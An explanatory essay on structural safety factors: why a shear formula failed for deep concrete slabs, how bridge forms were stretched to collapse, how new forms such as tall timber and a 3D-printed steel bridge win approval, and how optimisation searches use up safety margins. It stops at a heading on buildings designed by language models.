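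Concrete cracks long before it fails, and the rough faces of a crack still lock together and pass shear across it. Depth matters because cracks in a deeper member are farther apart at mid-depth, so each opens wider and its faces grip less well. For the concrete in Collins and colleagues' main test, their formula gives a shear stress of about 1.07 megapascals across a crack 1 millimetre wide, but only 0.40 megapascals across one 3.3 millimetres wide.

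To test this at full scale, they built a 48-tonne strip of slab four metres deep, 250 millimetres wide and 19 metres between supports. The largest previous shear test used a three-metre slab in Japan, according to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*. A hydraulic jack pressed down on the strip 12 metres from one support and seven from the other. The longer part had no stirrups, while the shorter part had roughly the minimum that ACI required.

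Before the test, the team invited academics and practising engineers to predict the result and received 66 entries. Half the predictions were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. The part without stirrups failed on the third day of testing, when the load reached 685 kilonewtons.

| Method | Predicted load at failure (kN) | Predicted load divided by test load |
|---|---|---|
| ACI, 2014 | 2,615 | 3.8 |
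| Canadian building and AASHTO bridge codes | 675 | 0.99 |
| ACI, 2019 | 394 | 0.58 |

The ratio of 3.8 slightly overstates the error in the formula, because it compares only the load from the jack and leaves out the strip's own weight. The total shear strength calculated under the 2014 rules was about 2.6 times the strip's real strength.

That was still more than the safety factors could cover. The code's resistance factor for shear, 0.75, combines with the usual load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 to give an overall factor of safety between 1.6 and 2.1. If a slab like the test strip had only just met the 2014 code, it would have failed at roughly 60 to 80 per cent of its nominal load. It would also have given little warning, since the strip had sagged by only about a two-thousandth of its span.

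The 2019 edition added a size factor for members without the minimum stirrups:

λ_s = √(2/(1 + d/10)), but no more than 1

with d in inches. At a depth of 10 inches, the factor is √(2/2), or 1.0, so small members lose nothing. At 150 inches it is √(2/16), or 0.35. The new rule underestimates the strength of the test strip partly because it also reduces the strength of members with little lengthwise steel, such as this one.

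The specimen belongs to a series tested at Toronto over a wide range of depths, so its result can be compared with the others to see whether it was unusually weak. In the table below, a value under 1 in the second or third column means the member was weaker than the code predicted.

| Effective depth (mm) | Real strength divided by ACI 2014 prediction | Real strength divided by Canadian prediction | ACI 2019 size factor |
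|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 450 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| 925 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| 1,400 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 1,890 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 3,840 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.35 |

The old formula works well for depths near those in its original tests and gets steadily worse beyond them. The Canadian method's predictions stay close to the measured strength throughout. The Toronto group helped develop the theory behind that method and also ran these tests, so results from other laboratories would be more independent evidence. But the steady decline in the second column does not depend on which theory is right.

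Stirrups largely remove the problem because they hold the cracks together. After the failure, the team clamped the broken part of the strip with external steel bars and then loaded the part that had stirrups. It carried 2,161 kilonewtons, though part of the improvement came from its shorter length.

Researchers had been warning about the effect of size for decades. In 1967, four years after ACI adopted its formula, G. N. J. Kani published *How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?* *One-Way Shear Strength of Thick Slabs and Wide Beams* (Sherwood, Lubell and colleagues, 2006) raised the concern again. Canada had already adopted a rule that accounted for size. Until 2019, a designer could enter a depth of five metres into ACI's formula without reaching a limit, because the code did not state the range of the original tests.

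### Tacoma Narrows

Engineers already knew how to check for the kind of failure that occurred in the deep slabs, even if their formula was inaccurate, but the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had not checked at all for the way it failed. The suspension bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet and stiffening girders only eight feet deep, a depth-to-span ratio of 1:350. Designers had been making decks shallower relative to their span for several years. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, has a ratio of 1:168, and the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge of 1939 had one of about 1:209.

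The accepted theory gave engineers good reason to make decks slender. It correctly showed that the main cables of a long suspension bridge, held taut by the weight of the deck, resist much of the load from traffic and wind. A shallow girder was therefore strong enough, as well as cheaper and more elegant. Designers accounted for wind by calculating its steady sideways pressure on the deck.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the steady pressure at 40 miles per hour is 16 per cent of the pressure at 100. A designer who checked for steady pressure alone would have seen a large margin. But the deck was light and flexible enough for the wind to twist it. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, which pushed it further in the direction it was already moving.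 Each twist took more energy from the wind than friction in the structure could absorb, and the motion grew until the hangers broke.

A larger safety factor on steady wind might have helped by accident, since a stronger girder would also have been stiffer. But nobody could have worked out how much larger it needed to be, because the calculation did not account for twisting. A limit on slenderness based on earlier bridges would have been cruder but more useful. Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling on the Ohio River in 1854, but designers had come to see those failures as problems of an older and weaker kind of bridge.

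### Does success lead to failure?

In 1977 two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, drew on Tacoma Narrows and other collapses to argue that engineers start out cautious with a new form, then make it longer or lighter as it succeeds. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the early examples becomes large enough to bring a structure down. Sibly's doctoral thesis that year dealt with failures due to "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations", as quoted in American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004).

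Discover lists the five collapses on which the theory rests:

| Bridge | Collapse | Form | Effect that designers neglected or underestimated | Years since previous collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways instability, though engineers still dispute the cause | – |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Iron girders on tall, slender piers | Wind | 32 |
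| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Steel cantilever truss | The bridge's own weight and the buckling of its compression members | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension bridge | Twisting in the wind | 33 |
| West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates during construction | 30 |

The Quebec Bridge fits the theory closely. Its designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and did not promptly recalculate the bridge's weight, which was much greater than they had assumed. Steel box girders also fit the theory. Firth's *Learning from history* describes them as a relatively new technology that many designers took up as it developed rapidly in the 1960s. The West Gate collapse killed 35 people, a few months after a similar bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed and killed four.

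Other details fit less well. The Tay Bridge had badly made iron castings as well as too little resistance to wind, and at West Gate workers had been removing bolts to flatten a buckle in the steel. These are gross errors, which can bring down a familiar form too. Still, gross errors and stretching may be connected, because a mistake that an older bridge would have survived may destroy one whose design is close to its form's limit.

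The larger problem is that Sibly and Walker studied only collapses. To learn whether stretching a form is dangerous, an engineer would also have to count the stretched designs that worked. The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, still stands. Its deck was much heavier than the one at Tacoma Narrows, and the weight steadied it in the wind. The theory would have been more useful if it could have distinguished the two bridges before 1940, but that required knowing that weight was protecting the larger one.

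Even so, stretching explains a good deal. The welded joints and deep slabs, which were not among Sibly and Walker's cases, show the same pattern, in which rules that worked for small members failed for larger ones. Ellingwood's NIST account of American practice also lists construction that "overreaches the state of the art" as a cause of failure, alongside overconfidence and ignorance. These examples support the idea that a neglected effect can become dominant as a form grows, but they don't show how often this happens.

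The theory's best-known claim is that such collapses happen about every 30 years. A common explanation is that an engineer's career lasts about that long, so the people who knew why the early designs were cautious have retired by the time others extend those designs. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, asks whether the interval might be a coincidence.

The dates look very regular. If the first and last collapses are fixed at 1847 and 1970, and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that no gap is shorter than 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. That calculation assumes that nobody chose which three to include. If a historian could choose the middle three from 20 notable collapses with random dates, there would be 1,140 possible sets, and on average 0.8 of them would be at least this regular by chance. Sibly chose his cases by cause, not date, which makes the pattern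 more interesting, but he still had to decide which bridges counted.

A better test is whether the theory predicted the next failure, which was due around 2000. No large bridge of a new type collapsed that year. Henry Petroski, an engineer who did much to popularize the theory, proposed footbridges as the latest example in a 2004 American Scientist article. London's Millennium Bridge had closed within days of opening in June 2000 because crowds made it sway sideways, an effect its designers had not allowed for. This fits the theory's idea of a neglected effect, although the bridge did not collapse.

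After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that it "might still be in the range". But the bridge was a steel truss from the 1960s, and investigators traced the collapse to joint plates that a design error had left too thin. If both this collapse and a footbridge that swayed in 2000 count as fulfilling the prediction, it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

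Larger collections of failures do not settle the matter. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database in which 1993 has almost twice as many failures as any other year, because the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded. New York State has many entries, probably because it ran the database and reported its own failures more carefully than other states did.

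## How is a new form admitted, and what does the restriction cost?

If codes admitted only forms with a test record, nobody could build the first example of a new form. Codes therefore give designers ways to win approval for a design outside the rules. These ways differ in the evidence they require and in who judges it.

### Routes for a design outside the rules

SBCA's *Alternative materials and Research reports* reproduces the 2015 IBC's clause on alternative materials and methods, which lets a designer use something the code does not describe if the local building official approves it. The official has to find that the alternative meets the code's intent and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. In a local version that eCode360 publishes, this means equivalent in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. If there is too little evidence, the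 official can require tests at the applicant's expense. An official who rejects the design has to explain why in writing.

Some of these qualities are easier to compare than others. A laboratory can test how a new kind of wall burns in an afternoon, but nobody can show in advance that a new glue will last 50 years. The official may also know little about the material. According to BNP Media, the 2024 edition therefore covers the qualifications of the experts who write technical reports and what their analysis must contain. A proposal to rewrite this part of the code, published by the International Code Council (2022), defined peer review as "an independent and objective technical review conducted by an approved third party".

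Peer review matters most in performance-based design, where the engineer, instead of following the usual rules, shows that a building will meet the goal those rules normally achieve. Engineers use it for concrete towers taller than the 240-foot limit in regions with strong earthquakes. For an ordinary building, the American load standard sets the goal at no more than a 10 per cent chance of collapse in the strongest earthquake it covers. The engineer makes a computer model whose members can crack and yield, then runs it through at least 11 earthquake records. Few building officials can judge such a model, so independent specialists examine its assumptions and results and advise the official, who makes the decision.

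The reviewers can catch a bad assumption only if they don't share it. In 1938, a panel that accepted the usual theory of suspension bridges would probably have approved Tacoma Narrows.

In Europe, engineers can also base a design on their own tests. Annex D of EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets out the basis of design, explains how to turn a few test results into a strength for use in calculations. The engineer first estimates the characteristic strength, which 95 per cent of specimens should exceed:

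X_k = m(1 − k_n V)

Here m is the average test result, V is the coefficient of variation, and k_n is a number that falls as the number of tests, n, rises. The engineer then divides X_k by a partial factor to get the design strength. The table shows the result for a part with average strength 100 and V = 0.10.

| Number of tests | k_n if V comes only from these tests | Characteristic strength | k_n if V is already known | Characteristic strength |
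|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 66 | 1.89 | 81 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 77 | 1.80 | 82 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 81 | 1.72 | 83 |
| Very many | 1.64 | 84 | 1.64 | 84 |

After three tests of an unfamiliar part, the designer must assume it is a fifth weaker than a well-studied part with the same results. More tests remove most of that reduction. The reduction is a fair allowance for not knowing the scatter, but it does not cover an error that all the specimens share. Hundreds of tests on shallow concrete beams would have given a precise value for V and still overestimated the strength of a four-metre slab.

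All three routes lead to approval of a particular project. To admit a form for everyone, somebody has to change the code.

### Tall timber buildings

Manufacturers make cross-laminated timber (CLT) by gluing layers of boards together, with each layer at right angles to the next. The panels are thick and stiff enough for the walls and floors of large buildings. Harte (2017) dates their introduction to the 1990s, but the IBC did not mention them until 2015, when it added a definition and a manufacturing standard. Even then, it limited heavy timber buildings to six storeys and 85 feet.

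Some developers did not wait for the limit to change. Building Design+Construction counted at least 35 timber buildings of seven to 24 storeys awaiting approval in 21 American jurisdictions. Officials in Britain, Norway and Canada had already approved timber buildings of up to 18 storeys. Without a change to the code, American developers had to convince the local building official to approve each project.

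In late 2015 the American Wood Council, a trade association, asked the International Code Council to study the question. The resulting committee included fire officials, engineers, architects and representatives of the concrete, steel and masonry industries. *Review of the Code Development Efforts for Tall Mass Timber Buildings*, by Koch, Hunter and Amini, describes the committee's work from the wood council's side, since all three work there. The committee's most demanding goal was that a building should not collapse even if all its contents burned and the sprinklers failed.

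In 2012 a laboratory had already tested a single five-layer wall panel by loading it with 87,000 pounds and heating one side. The target was two hours of resistance, and the flames took three hours and six minutes to get through. A furnished room is a harder test because exposed timber can add fuel to the fire, so in 2017 the committee had a two-storey timber building built in a federal fire laboratory, with a furnished one-bedroom apartment on each floor. *Groundbreaking* (Bland, 2019) describes the five test fires.

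| Date in 2017 | Exposed timber | Sprinklers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | None | Off | No significant charring after three hours |
| 31 May | About 30 per cent of the ceiling in two rooms | Off | Timber largely stopped burning once the contents had gone |
| 20 June | One wall in each of two rooms | Off | Same as on 31 May |
| 27 June | All surfaces in two rooms | Normal | One sprinkler controlled the fire |
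| 29 June | All surfaces in two rooms | Water delayed by 23 minutes | Sprinklers quickly controlled the fire |

Exposed timber can stop burning because its surface turns to char, which insulates the wood underneath. As the room cools, the wood no longer gets enough heat to keep burning. A test succeeded only if the temperature fell below 300°C, the point at which exposed timber can reignite, within four hours.

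The committee used fire tests on a two-storey building to justify a limit of 18 storeys. That is reasonable as long as the fire stays in one apartment, as it did in the tests, because a room on the 15th floor burns much like one on the second. But people need longer to leave a taller building, and a collapse would kill more people. The 2021 IBC therefore created three classes, with stricter conditions for taller buildings.

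| Class | Most storeys | Greatest height (feet) | Timber that may be exposed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type IV-A | 18 | 270 | None |
| Type IV-B | 12 | 180 | Limited areas |
| Type IV-C | 9 | 85 | Most surfaces |

In the tallest class, the structure has to resist fire for two or three hours, depending on the part. Two-thirds of the required time has to come from noncombustible protection, usually gypsum board, and one-third from the timber itself (STRUCTURE magazine, 2020). Further conditions include noncombustible stair and lift enclosures in buildings of more than 12 storeys (Civil + Structural Engineer). A building with a fully noncombustible structure can still be any height (STRUCTURE magazine, *How Tall Mass Timber Touches the Sky and Matches the Fire Performance*).

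Critics at the 2018 hearings objected that the proposals went too far and lacked technical support. The committee answered in the International Code Council's *TWB Response to Concerns Raised at Hearings* (2018) by citing the fire tests. In February 2019 the council announced that its voting members had approved all 14 proposals.

The committee had been cautious about exposed timber partly because heat can soften the glue, making charred layers fall off and expose fresh wood, so the fire grows again. The panels in the 2017 tests lacked heat-resistant glue, which the manufacturing standard began to require in 2018. In 2020 the Swedish research institute RISE burned five more rooms built with the new panels, with more of the ceiling exposed, and the fires did not regrow. WoodWorks' *Status of Building Code Allowances for Tall Mass Timber in the IBC* (2026) describes the effect on the code for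 Type IV-B buildings. The 2021 edition allowed builders to leave 20 per cent of the ceiling exposed, and the 2024 edition allows 100 per cent.

During work on the 2027 edition, the concrete and masonry industries tried to restore tighter limits on exposed ceilings. The American Wood Council's *2027 I-Code Development Continues* reports that the attempt failed at a committee hearing in 2025. The council also won approval for a proposal to drop sealants and adhesives from timber joints where fire safety does not require them. Every side in these votes had a commercial interest, so the fire tests are much better evidence than the votes.

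Although the new height limits allow 18-storey timber buildings, CLT walls alone can't usually provide the earthquake resistance for one. The 2022 load standard was the first to give design factors for such walls. It has the designer divide the elastic earthquake force by only 3 or 4, compared with 8 for the most ductile steel frames, and it limits the walls to 65 feet. A timber building taller than that needs a concrete core, steel bracing or another approved system to resist the sideways force, unless its engineers take the performance-based route.

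The 2021 code was published about five years after the wood council's request, and the panels were approved for tall buildings some 25 years after they arrived. The code did not cause all of this delay, because builders and manufacturers needed part of the time to learn the method. The wait also gave researchers time to find and fix the weakness in the glue. By April 2026, WoodWorks listed 38 states that had adopted the tall timber rules, although its list includes Texas, which MiTek's chart still shows on the 2012 code.

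### A printed steel bridge in Amsterdam

The MX3D footbridge in Amsterdam shows what approval takes when no code change is expected. Joris Laarman's design studio and its offshoot company, MX3D, used industrial robots fitted with welding equipment to build the bridge, which spans about ten metres, from layers of molten stainless steel. *Numerical Modelling of the World's First Metal 3D Printed Bridge* explains that its intricate shape, uneven surface and unusual material put it outside every existing design standard.

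The city turned down the first design because boats could hit its lower limbs, according to Ingenia's *3D printing a bridge with a twin*. That objection would have applied to the same design in any steel. The engineering firm Arup then suggested a simpler U-shaped beam, and Laarman adjusted its form to follow the calculated stresses.

Printed steel raised problems of its own. The weld layers could contain trapped impurities or fail to fuse, and the metal's stiffness varied. The engineers therefore tested samples cut at different angles to the layers and used Annex D to calculate design values. Joosten (2019), in *3D printed bridge*, gives the results:

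| Property | Average | Characteristic | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the thinner plate (mm) | 3.57 | 3.14 | 2.81 |
| Yield stress (megapascals) | 267 | 235 | 202 |

A strip of the plate yields when the pull on each millimetre of its width reaches the thickness times the yield stress. That is 3.57 × 267, or 953 newtons, with the average values and 2.81 × 202, or 568 newtons, with the design values. The tests therefore led to a margin of about 1.7 on the plate's strength, before the engineers added any margin on the loads. Under the Eurocodes, a designer using ordinary rolled steel can assume its full specified strength. The printed bridge needed a larger allowance because its builders had less control over the material and less experience with it.

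The engineers also checked for buckling, crack growth and the weight of a police horse standing on one spot. They decided that welders should repair any flaw deeper than 2 millimetres in a critical area, though Joosten's slides leave open how inspectors would find one.

Load tests on the whole bridge followed. *Testing and initial verification of the world's first metal 3D printed bridge* (Gardner, Kyvelou and colleagues, 2020) describes a test at the full everyday design load, after which visitors could cross the bridge under supervision at a design festival in 2018. In 2019 the bridge passed a test under 20 tonnes, about 860 kilograms per square metre of deck. In Imperial College London's *Researchers constructing world’s largest 3D-printed bridge reach milestone*, Leroy Gardner, who led the university's work, says an earlier test had agreed with the computer simulation.

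The simulation did much worse on vibration. *Dynamic testing and analysis of the world's first metal 3D printed bridge* (2022) reports that people walking across made the bridge vibrate three times as much as the model and current design guidance had predicted. The model also predicted a main natural frequency of 4.31 hertz, while measurements gave 5.19 to 5.32. Excessive vibration on a footbridge is usually a matter of comfort. The same model had been accurate for still loads, so its accuracy on one kind of test was poor evidence that it would be accurate on another.

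A test also could not show how the metal would age. Glashier, Kromanis and Buchanan note in *Temperature-based measurement interpretation of the MX3D Bridge* that the long-term behaviour of printed metal structures is unknown. The engineers limited this risk by designing the bridge for a life of only five years and fitting it with more than 100 sensors. It opened in July 2021 and was to stand for two years. Fabbaloo reported that it was removed when the permit expired.

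Dezeen's *Joris Laarman's 3D-printed stainless steel bridge finally opens in Amsterdam* puts the time from launch to opening at six years. Approval accounts for only part of that, because the team also spent time inventing the printing process. But an ordinary ten-metre steel footbridge would not need testing by a university or a two-year permit from the city. The next printed bridge can't simply rely on this one's approval, because a different shape, wire or welding speed could change its strength.

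A research team in the Netherlands similarly used testing to get a printed concrete bridge certified for public use. *Design of a 3D printed concrete bridge by testing* notes that most full-scale printed concrete structures had no such certificate, so their builders could only display them as prototypes.

### How much strength goes unused

Cautious design uses extra material even within the rules. In *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, Moynihan and Allwood (2014) measured how much in 23 ordinary British buildings, mostly schools, offices and flats, using designs from three engineering firms. They checked each beam for bending, shear, axial force, buckling, combined axial force and bending, and sag. For each check, they divided the calculated value by the maximum the code allowed, and they called the highest of these ratios the beam's utilization. A beam with a utilization of 1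 only just meets the code.

Across 10,130 beams, the average utilization for a building was 0.40. Heavier beams had higher utilization, so weighting by mass raised the average to 0.54. On average, 39 per cent of a building's beams had a utilization of 0.20 or less, and only 18 per cent were above 0.80. Columns averaged 0.49.

The researchers left out 2,657 beams, most of them because they appeared overloaded and somebody had presumably corrected them later. Leaving these out lowers the average utilization, but the average over all the beams would still be below 0.5 even if every missing beam had a utilization of 0.9. The study also did not check floor vibration, which governed the design of large parts of three buildings. Those buildings had above-average utilization by mass, so vibration does not explain the low figures.

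The main cause is what engineers call rationalization. A designer sizes the most heavily loaded beam on a floor and then uses the same size for its neighbours. In a typical building, five sizes made up more than three-quarters of the beams. In interviews, several of the designers said they had repeated sizes to simplify buying and construction, and most were surprised at how low the averages were.

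The study measured use against the code limit, so it separates the designers' caution from the code's. Moynihan and Allwood put the safety margin in the Eurocode for steel at 1.3 to 1.45, and calculate that designers could reach an average utilization of about 0.9, because each beam size in the catalogue has roughly 85 per cent of the capacity of the next size up. If the code's margin is 1.4, the average beam by mass has 1.4/0.54, or about 2.6, times the strength needed for its nominal load, and this factor can be split into three parts.

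| Source of extra strength | Multiplies strength by | Steel saved by removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Code margin | 1.40 | 29 per cent |
| Repetition and other design choices (0.54 to 0.90) | 1.67 | 40 per cent |
| Gaps between catalogue sizes (0.90 to 1.00) | 1.11 | 10 per cent |

Nobody could safely remove the whole code margin, so designers' choices account for most of the steel a building could realistically do without. But the code's share may be larger for some parts. Moynihan and Allwood cite experiments in which most of the measured strengths were almost double what the Eurocode predicted.

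The last column assumes that a beam with half the strength needs half the steel. Moynihan and Allwood make the same assumption but get a saving of 36 per cent instead of 40, because they subtract 0.54 from 0.90 instead of dividing 0.54 by 0.90. The assumption affects the result more than this slip does, because when a designer shrinks a beam in proportion, its bending strength falls with the cube of its size and its weight only with the square. The saving is then 1 − 0.6^(2/3), or about 29 per cent.

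If the paper's 36 per cent saving applied to all of the 290 million tonnes of steel that went into buildings worldwide each year, it would save 106 million tonnes of steel and 214 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A 29 per cent saving would avoid about 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both totals are large extrapolations from 23 British buildings. Portal frames, the simple frames used for warehouses and sheds, take a third of construction steel, but the sample included none.

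Moynihan and Allwood also claim that the surplus steel does not make buildings safer, which goes too far. Doubling the load, as happened with the steel rods at the Hyatt Regency, would bring down a beam at its limit, but a beam with a utilization of 0.40 can survive it. Trimming every beam to a utilization of 0.9 would also remove some of the hidden strength that the code's calibration relies on. However, much of the surplus is in the wrong place. It is largest in lightly loaded beams near the edges of buildings, and it does not strengthen a badly designed connection.

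### What common rules save

Designers repeat beam sizes because labour has become expensive. In Britain, fabricating steelwork cost about as much as the steel itself in 1960 and 2.88 times as much in 1990. A floor with few sizes takes less time to draw, cut and bolt together, and workers are less likely to put a beam in the wrong place. Moynihan and Allwood cite two earlier authors who thought repetition stopped saving money once it added too much weight. One put the limit at 5 to 10 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Neither gave a basis for the figure, and nobody had worked out whether the much larger surplus in these buildings was worth its cost.

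One building in the sample had an average utilization of 0.90. Its engineer said there was enough time to design it thoroughly and there were no late changes. But the sample included only 35 beams from this building, so it is weak evidence that a large office block could reach that utilization on an ordinary budget.

Common rules also make designs easier to check. An official can compare a concrete beam's depth with a sixteenth of its span in seconds, whereas a performance-based design for a tower needs review by a panel of specialists. An engineer who joins a project halfway through can follow a colleague's calculations because both learned the same code. If an owner and a builder disagree about whether a floor is strong enough, they can at least start from the same formula and loads.

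The 2027 IBC extends this benefit to buildings made in factories. Manufacturers of wall panels and whole rooms have faced approval procedures that differ from place to place, even for the same product. Contractor's *New I-Code Provisions Could Reduce Approval Barriers for Off-Site Construction* reports that the new edition includes common standards for reviewing these parts, and that seven states had already adopted them. The code's publisher expects the standards to reduce delays. The added rules should make this unfamiliar way of building easier to use, because manufacturers will no longer have to justify the same product again in every town.

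The safety factor can shrink as knowledge grows. British codes required a factor of 4 for steel in the 1880s, when mills began to roll structural sections in quantity, while today's Eurocode uses 1.3 to 1.45. Steel became more consistent, and plastic theory let designers use more of its strength.

Measurements on real structures could bring further reductions. Robert Mair, a civil engineer at Cambridge, has long argued for building sensors into structures to learn how they behave. Ingenia reports that sensors in the deep concrete shafts of London's Crossrail and Thames Tideway projects showed that the walls bent very little, so future shafts could use far less steel reinforcement. Mair thinks better data could eventually make foundation piles 10 per cent thinner and retaining walls up to 20 per cent thinner. Either change would need a cautious revision of the codes, whereas designers could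 already use lighter steel beams under the current rules.

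## Does a safety factor hold when the designer searches hard for the best design?

Committees set safety factors on the assumption that future designs will behave much like the ones tested. When Galambos compared tests of continuous steel beams with the theory, nobody had picked those beams because the theory overestimated their strength. The assumption is reasonable if designers size a beam from a table. But if a computer compares a million designs and keeps the one with the greatest calculated strength for its weight, it will tend to keep a design whose strength the formula overestimates. The formula is still as accurate on average, but its error in the chosen design is larger.

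### Making two failures coincide

Structural engineers met this problem long before AI. A truss column, such as a lattice mast, has long slender bars called flanges with bracing between them. The whole column can bow sideways, or a flange can buckle between two braces. If the whole column would buckle at a load of 120 and a flange at 80, the column fails at 80. An optimiser therefore shifts material from resisting the first kind of buckling to resisting the second until both loads are about 100. Byskov's *Mode Interaction in Structures* (2004) describes this as the optimum in theory, but adds that small imperfections may erode it. Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, who were among the first to analyse the truss column this way, warned in the 1970s that optimising against buckling tends to produce structures that are sensitive to imperfections.

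A real column is never perfectly straight, so it starts to bend as soon as it carries load. Bending squeezes the flange on the inside of the curve, where small kinks grow and make the flange less stiff. The column then bends further and squeezes that flange harder. The column could tolerate a small imperfection if only the whole column buckled or only the flange did, but not when both happen together.

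Dubina and Ungureanu (2014), in *Erosion of Interactive Buckling Load of Thin-Walled Steel Bar Members*, measure the loss as

ψ = 1 − N_u/N_cr

where N_cr is the buckling load of the perfect member and N_u is what the real one carries. They cite a classic calculation by van der Neut for a box column. Where the two buckling loads coincided, waviness of a fifth of the flange thickness cut the strength by 30 per cent. In a flange 2 millimetres thick, that is a ripple of 0.4 millimetres.

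The factor needed to make up for such a loss is 1/(1 − ψ):

| Interaction between buckling modes | Strength lost | Factor needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Up to 10 per cent | Up to 1.11 |
| Moderate | 10 to 30 per cent | 1.11 to 1.43 |
| Strong | 30 to 50 per cent | 1.43 to 2.00 |
| Very strong | Over 50 per cent | Over 2.00 |

According to Dubina and Ungureanu, code safety coefficients can deal with weak and moderate interaction, but the stronger classes need more detailed analysis. A 40 per cent loss of strength uses up a factor of 5/3, even if the loads and the steel are exactly as expected.

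The optimised column may still be the best one. Dubina and Ungureanu point out that real strength, like the loss of strength, is greatest where the two loads coincide. Suppose one column has coinciding loads, a calculated strength of 100 and a real strength of 70, and another of the same weight has a calculated strength of 75 and a real strength of 68. The first is slightly stronger, but it loses 30 per cent of its calculated strength, while the second loses 9 per cent. A committee that had tested only columns like the second would therefore set a safety margin too small for the first.

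One remedy is to give the optimiser a better description of failure. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, explain that requiring a high buckling load does not reliably control sensitivity to imperfections. They therefore also constrain what happens just after buckling. For a perfect structure, the load a buckle of size ξ can carry is roughly

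λ = λ₁(1 + αξ + βξ²)

where λ₁ is the load at which buckling begins. If α is zero and β is positive, the structure can take more load as it buckles. If β is negative, its capacity drops, and a small imperfection can bring failure early. Keeping α near zero and β above a chosen minimum made their optimised trusses and frames less sensitive.

The extra check has its own weaknesses. For a simple column, the correct β is a quarter of λ₁, but Ferrari and Sigmund got −0.89λ₁ when they used a common way of measuring strain. Dividing the column into smaller pieces would not have fixed this, because the error was in the model. That error makes a sound column look dangerous. Byskov describes the opposite error. A well-known method of analysis, which he helped to develop, gives zero sensitivity for a truss column whose ends cannot turn, because positive and negative terms cancel. An optimiser relying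 on that method could favour such columns because the method misses their weakness.

Another remedy is to optimise for low scatter in the buckling load as well as a high average. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, distributed a fixed volume of material among the bars of a dome. They generated many slightly misshapen versions of each design and calculated the buckling load of each one. A dome chosen on both criteria had 49 per cent of the standard deviation of the dome with the highest average buckling load, but only 65 per cent of its average.

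This trade-off is not obviously worthwhile. At three standard deviations below average, the second dome is stronger only if the first has a coefficient of variation above about 0.23. With less scatter than that, the first dome, which has the higher average strength, is also stronger at that level. Optimising for robustness can therefore waste strength if the designer gives scatter too much weight.

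### How much margin a search uses up

An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. A designer has 100 candidates that are in fact equally strong. The formula's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent (strictly, 0.10 in the logarithm of strength). The designer picks the candidate with the highest predicted strength. Since the candidates don't differ, its whole advantage is error. The typical overestimate is

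e^(s × m)

where s is the standard deviation of the error and m is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates m is 2.51, which gives an overestimate of 1.29. For a million it is 4.86, which gives 1.63.

| Candidates compared | Error of 7 per cent | Error of 10 per cent | Error of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
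| 100 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 2.65 |

A safety factor of 5/3, or 1.67, is barely enough when the designer searches a million candidates using estimates with an error of 10 per cent. It leaves only 2 per cent for weak steel, heavy loads and everything else the factor is meant to cover.

A search for the best design can exploit errors in the formula but not variation in the steel, because the mill has not made the steel yet. For the continuous beams in Galambos's tests, the formula's error was 7 per cent, so even a very large search would leave a safety factor of about 1.19. The forms that engineers understand best are therefore the safest to optimise.

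The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because errors in similar designs are rarely independent. If every candidate has the same type of joint and the formula overestimates that joint's strength, the error doesn't favor one candidate over another. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the overestimate for a million candidates falls from 1.63 to 1.24. The shared error remains, but ordinary calibration can cover it if somebody has tested that type of joint.

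Real differences in strength help too. Suppose the candidates' true strengths also vary by 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, half of the winner's calculated advantage is then real. With a million candidates, the winner is typically 1.41 times as strong as the average candidate, and the formula overestimates its strength by another factor of 1.41. The overestimate would do no harm if the designer kept all the extra strength, but designers usually optimise to save material. They trim the winner until its calculated strength just meets the code. This removes the real gain but leaves the overestimate, which reduces a safety factor of 1.67 to an effective 1.18.

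Rare, large errors are a worse problem. Suppose that for one candidate in 10,000 the formula misses a way the structure can fail and overestimates its strength threefold. A designer who compares 100 candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing such a candidate. A search through a million will find about 100 and almost certainly choose one of them. The safety factor of 1.67 is too small to cover a threefold error. A computer could approve Bagi's five-block arch, for example, although any engineer can see that it will fall. A person sketching arches would hardly ever draw it by accident.

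The designer can check the winning design again by a second method. If the second method's errors are unrelated to the first's, the search has not selected for them, and the new prediction is right on average. This works only once, because if the designer keeps searching until a design passes both checks, the search selects for the second method's errors too.

### Buildings designed by language models

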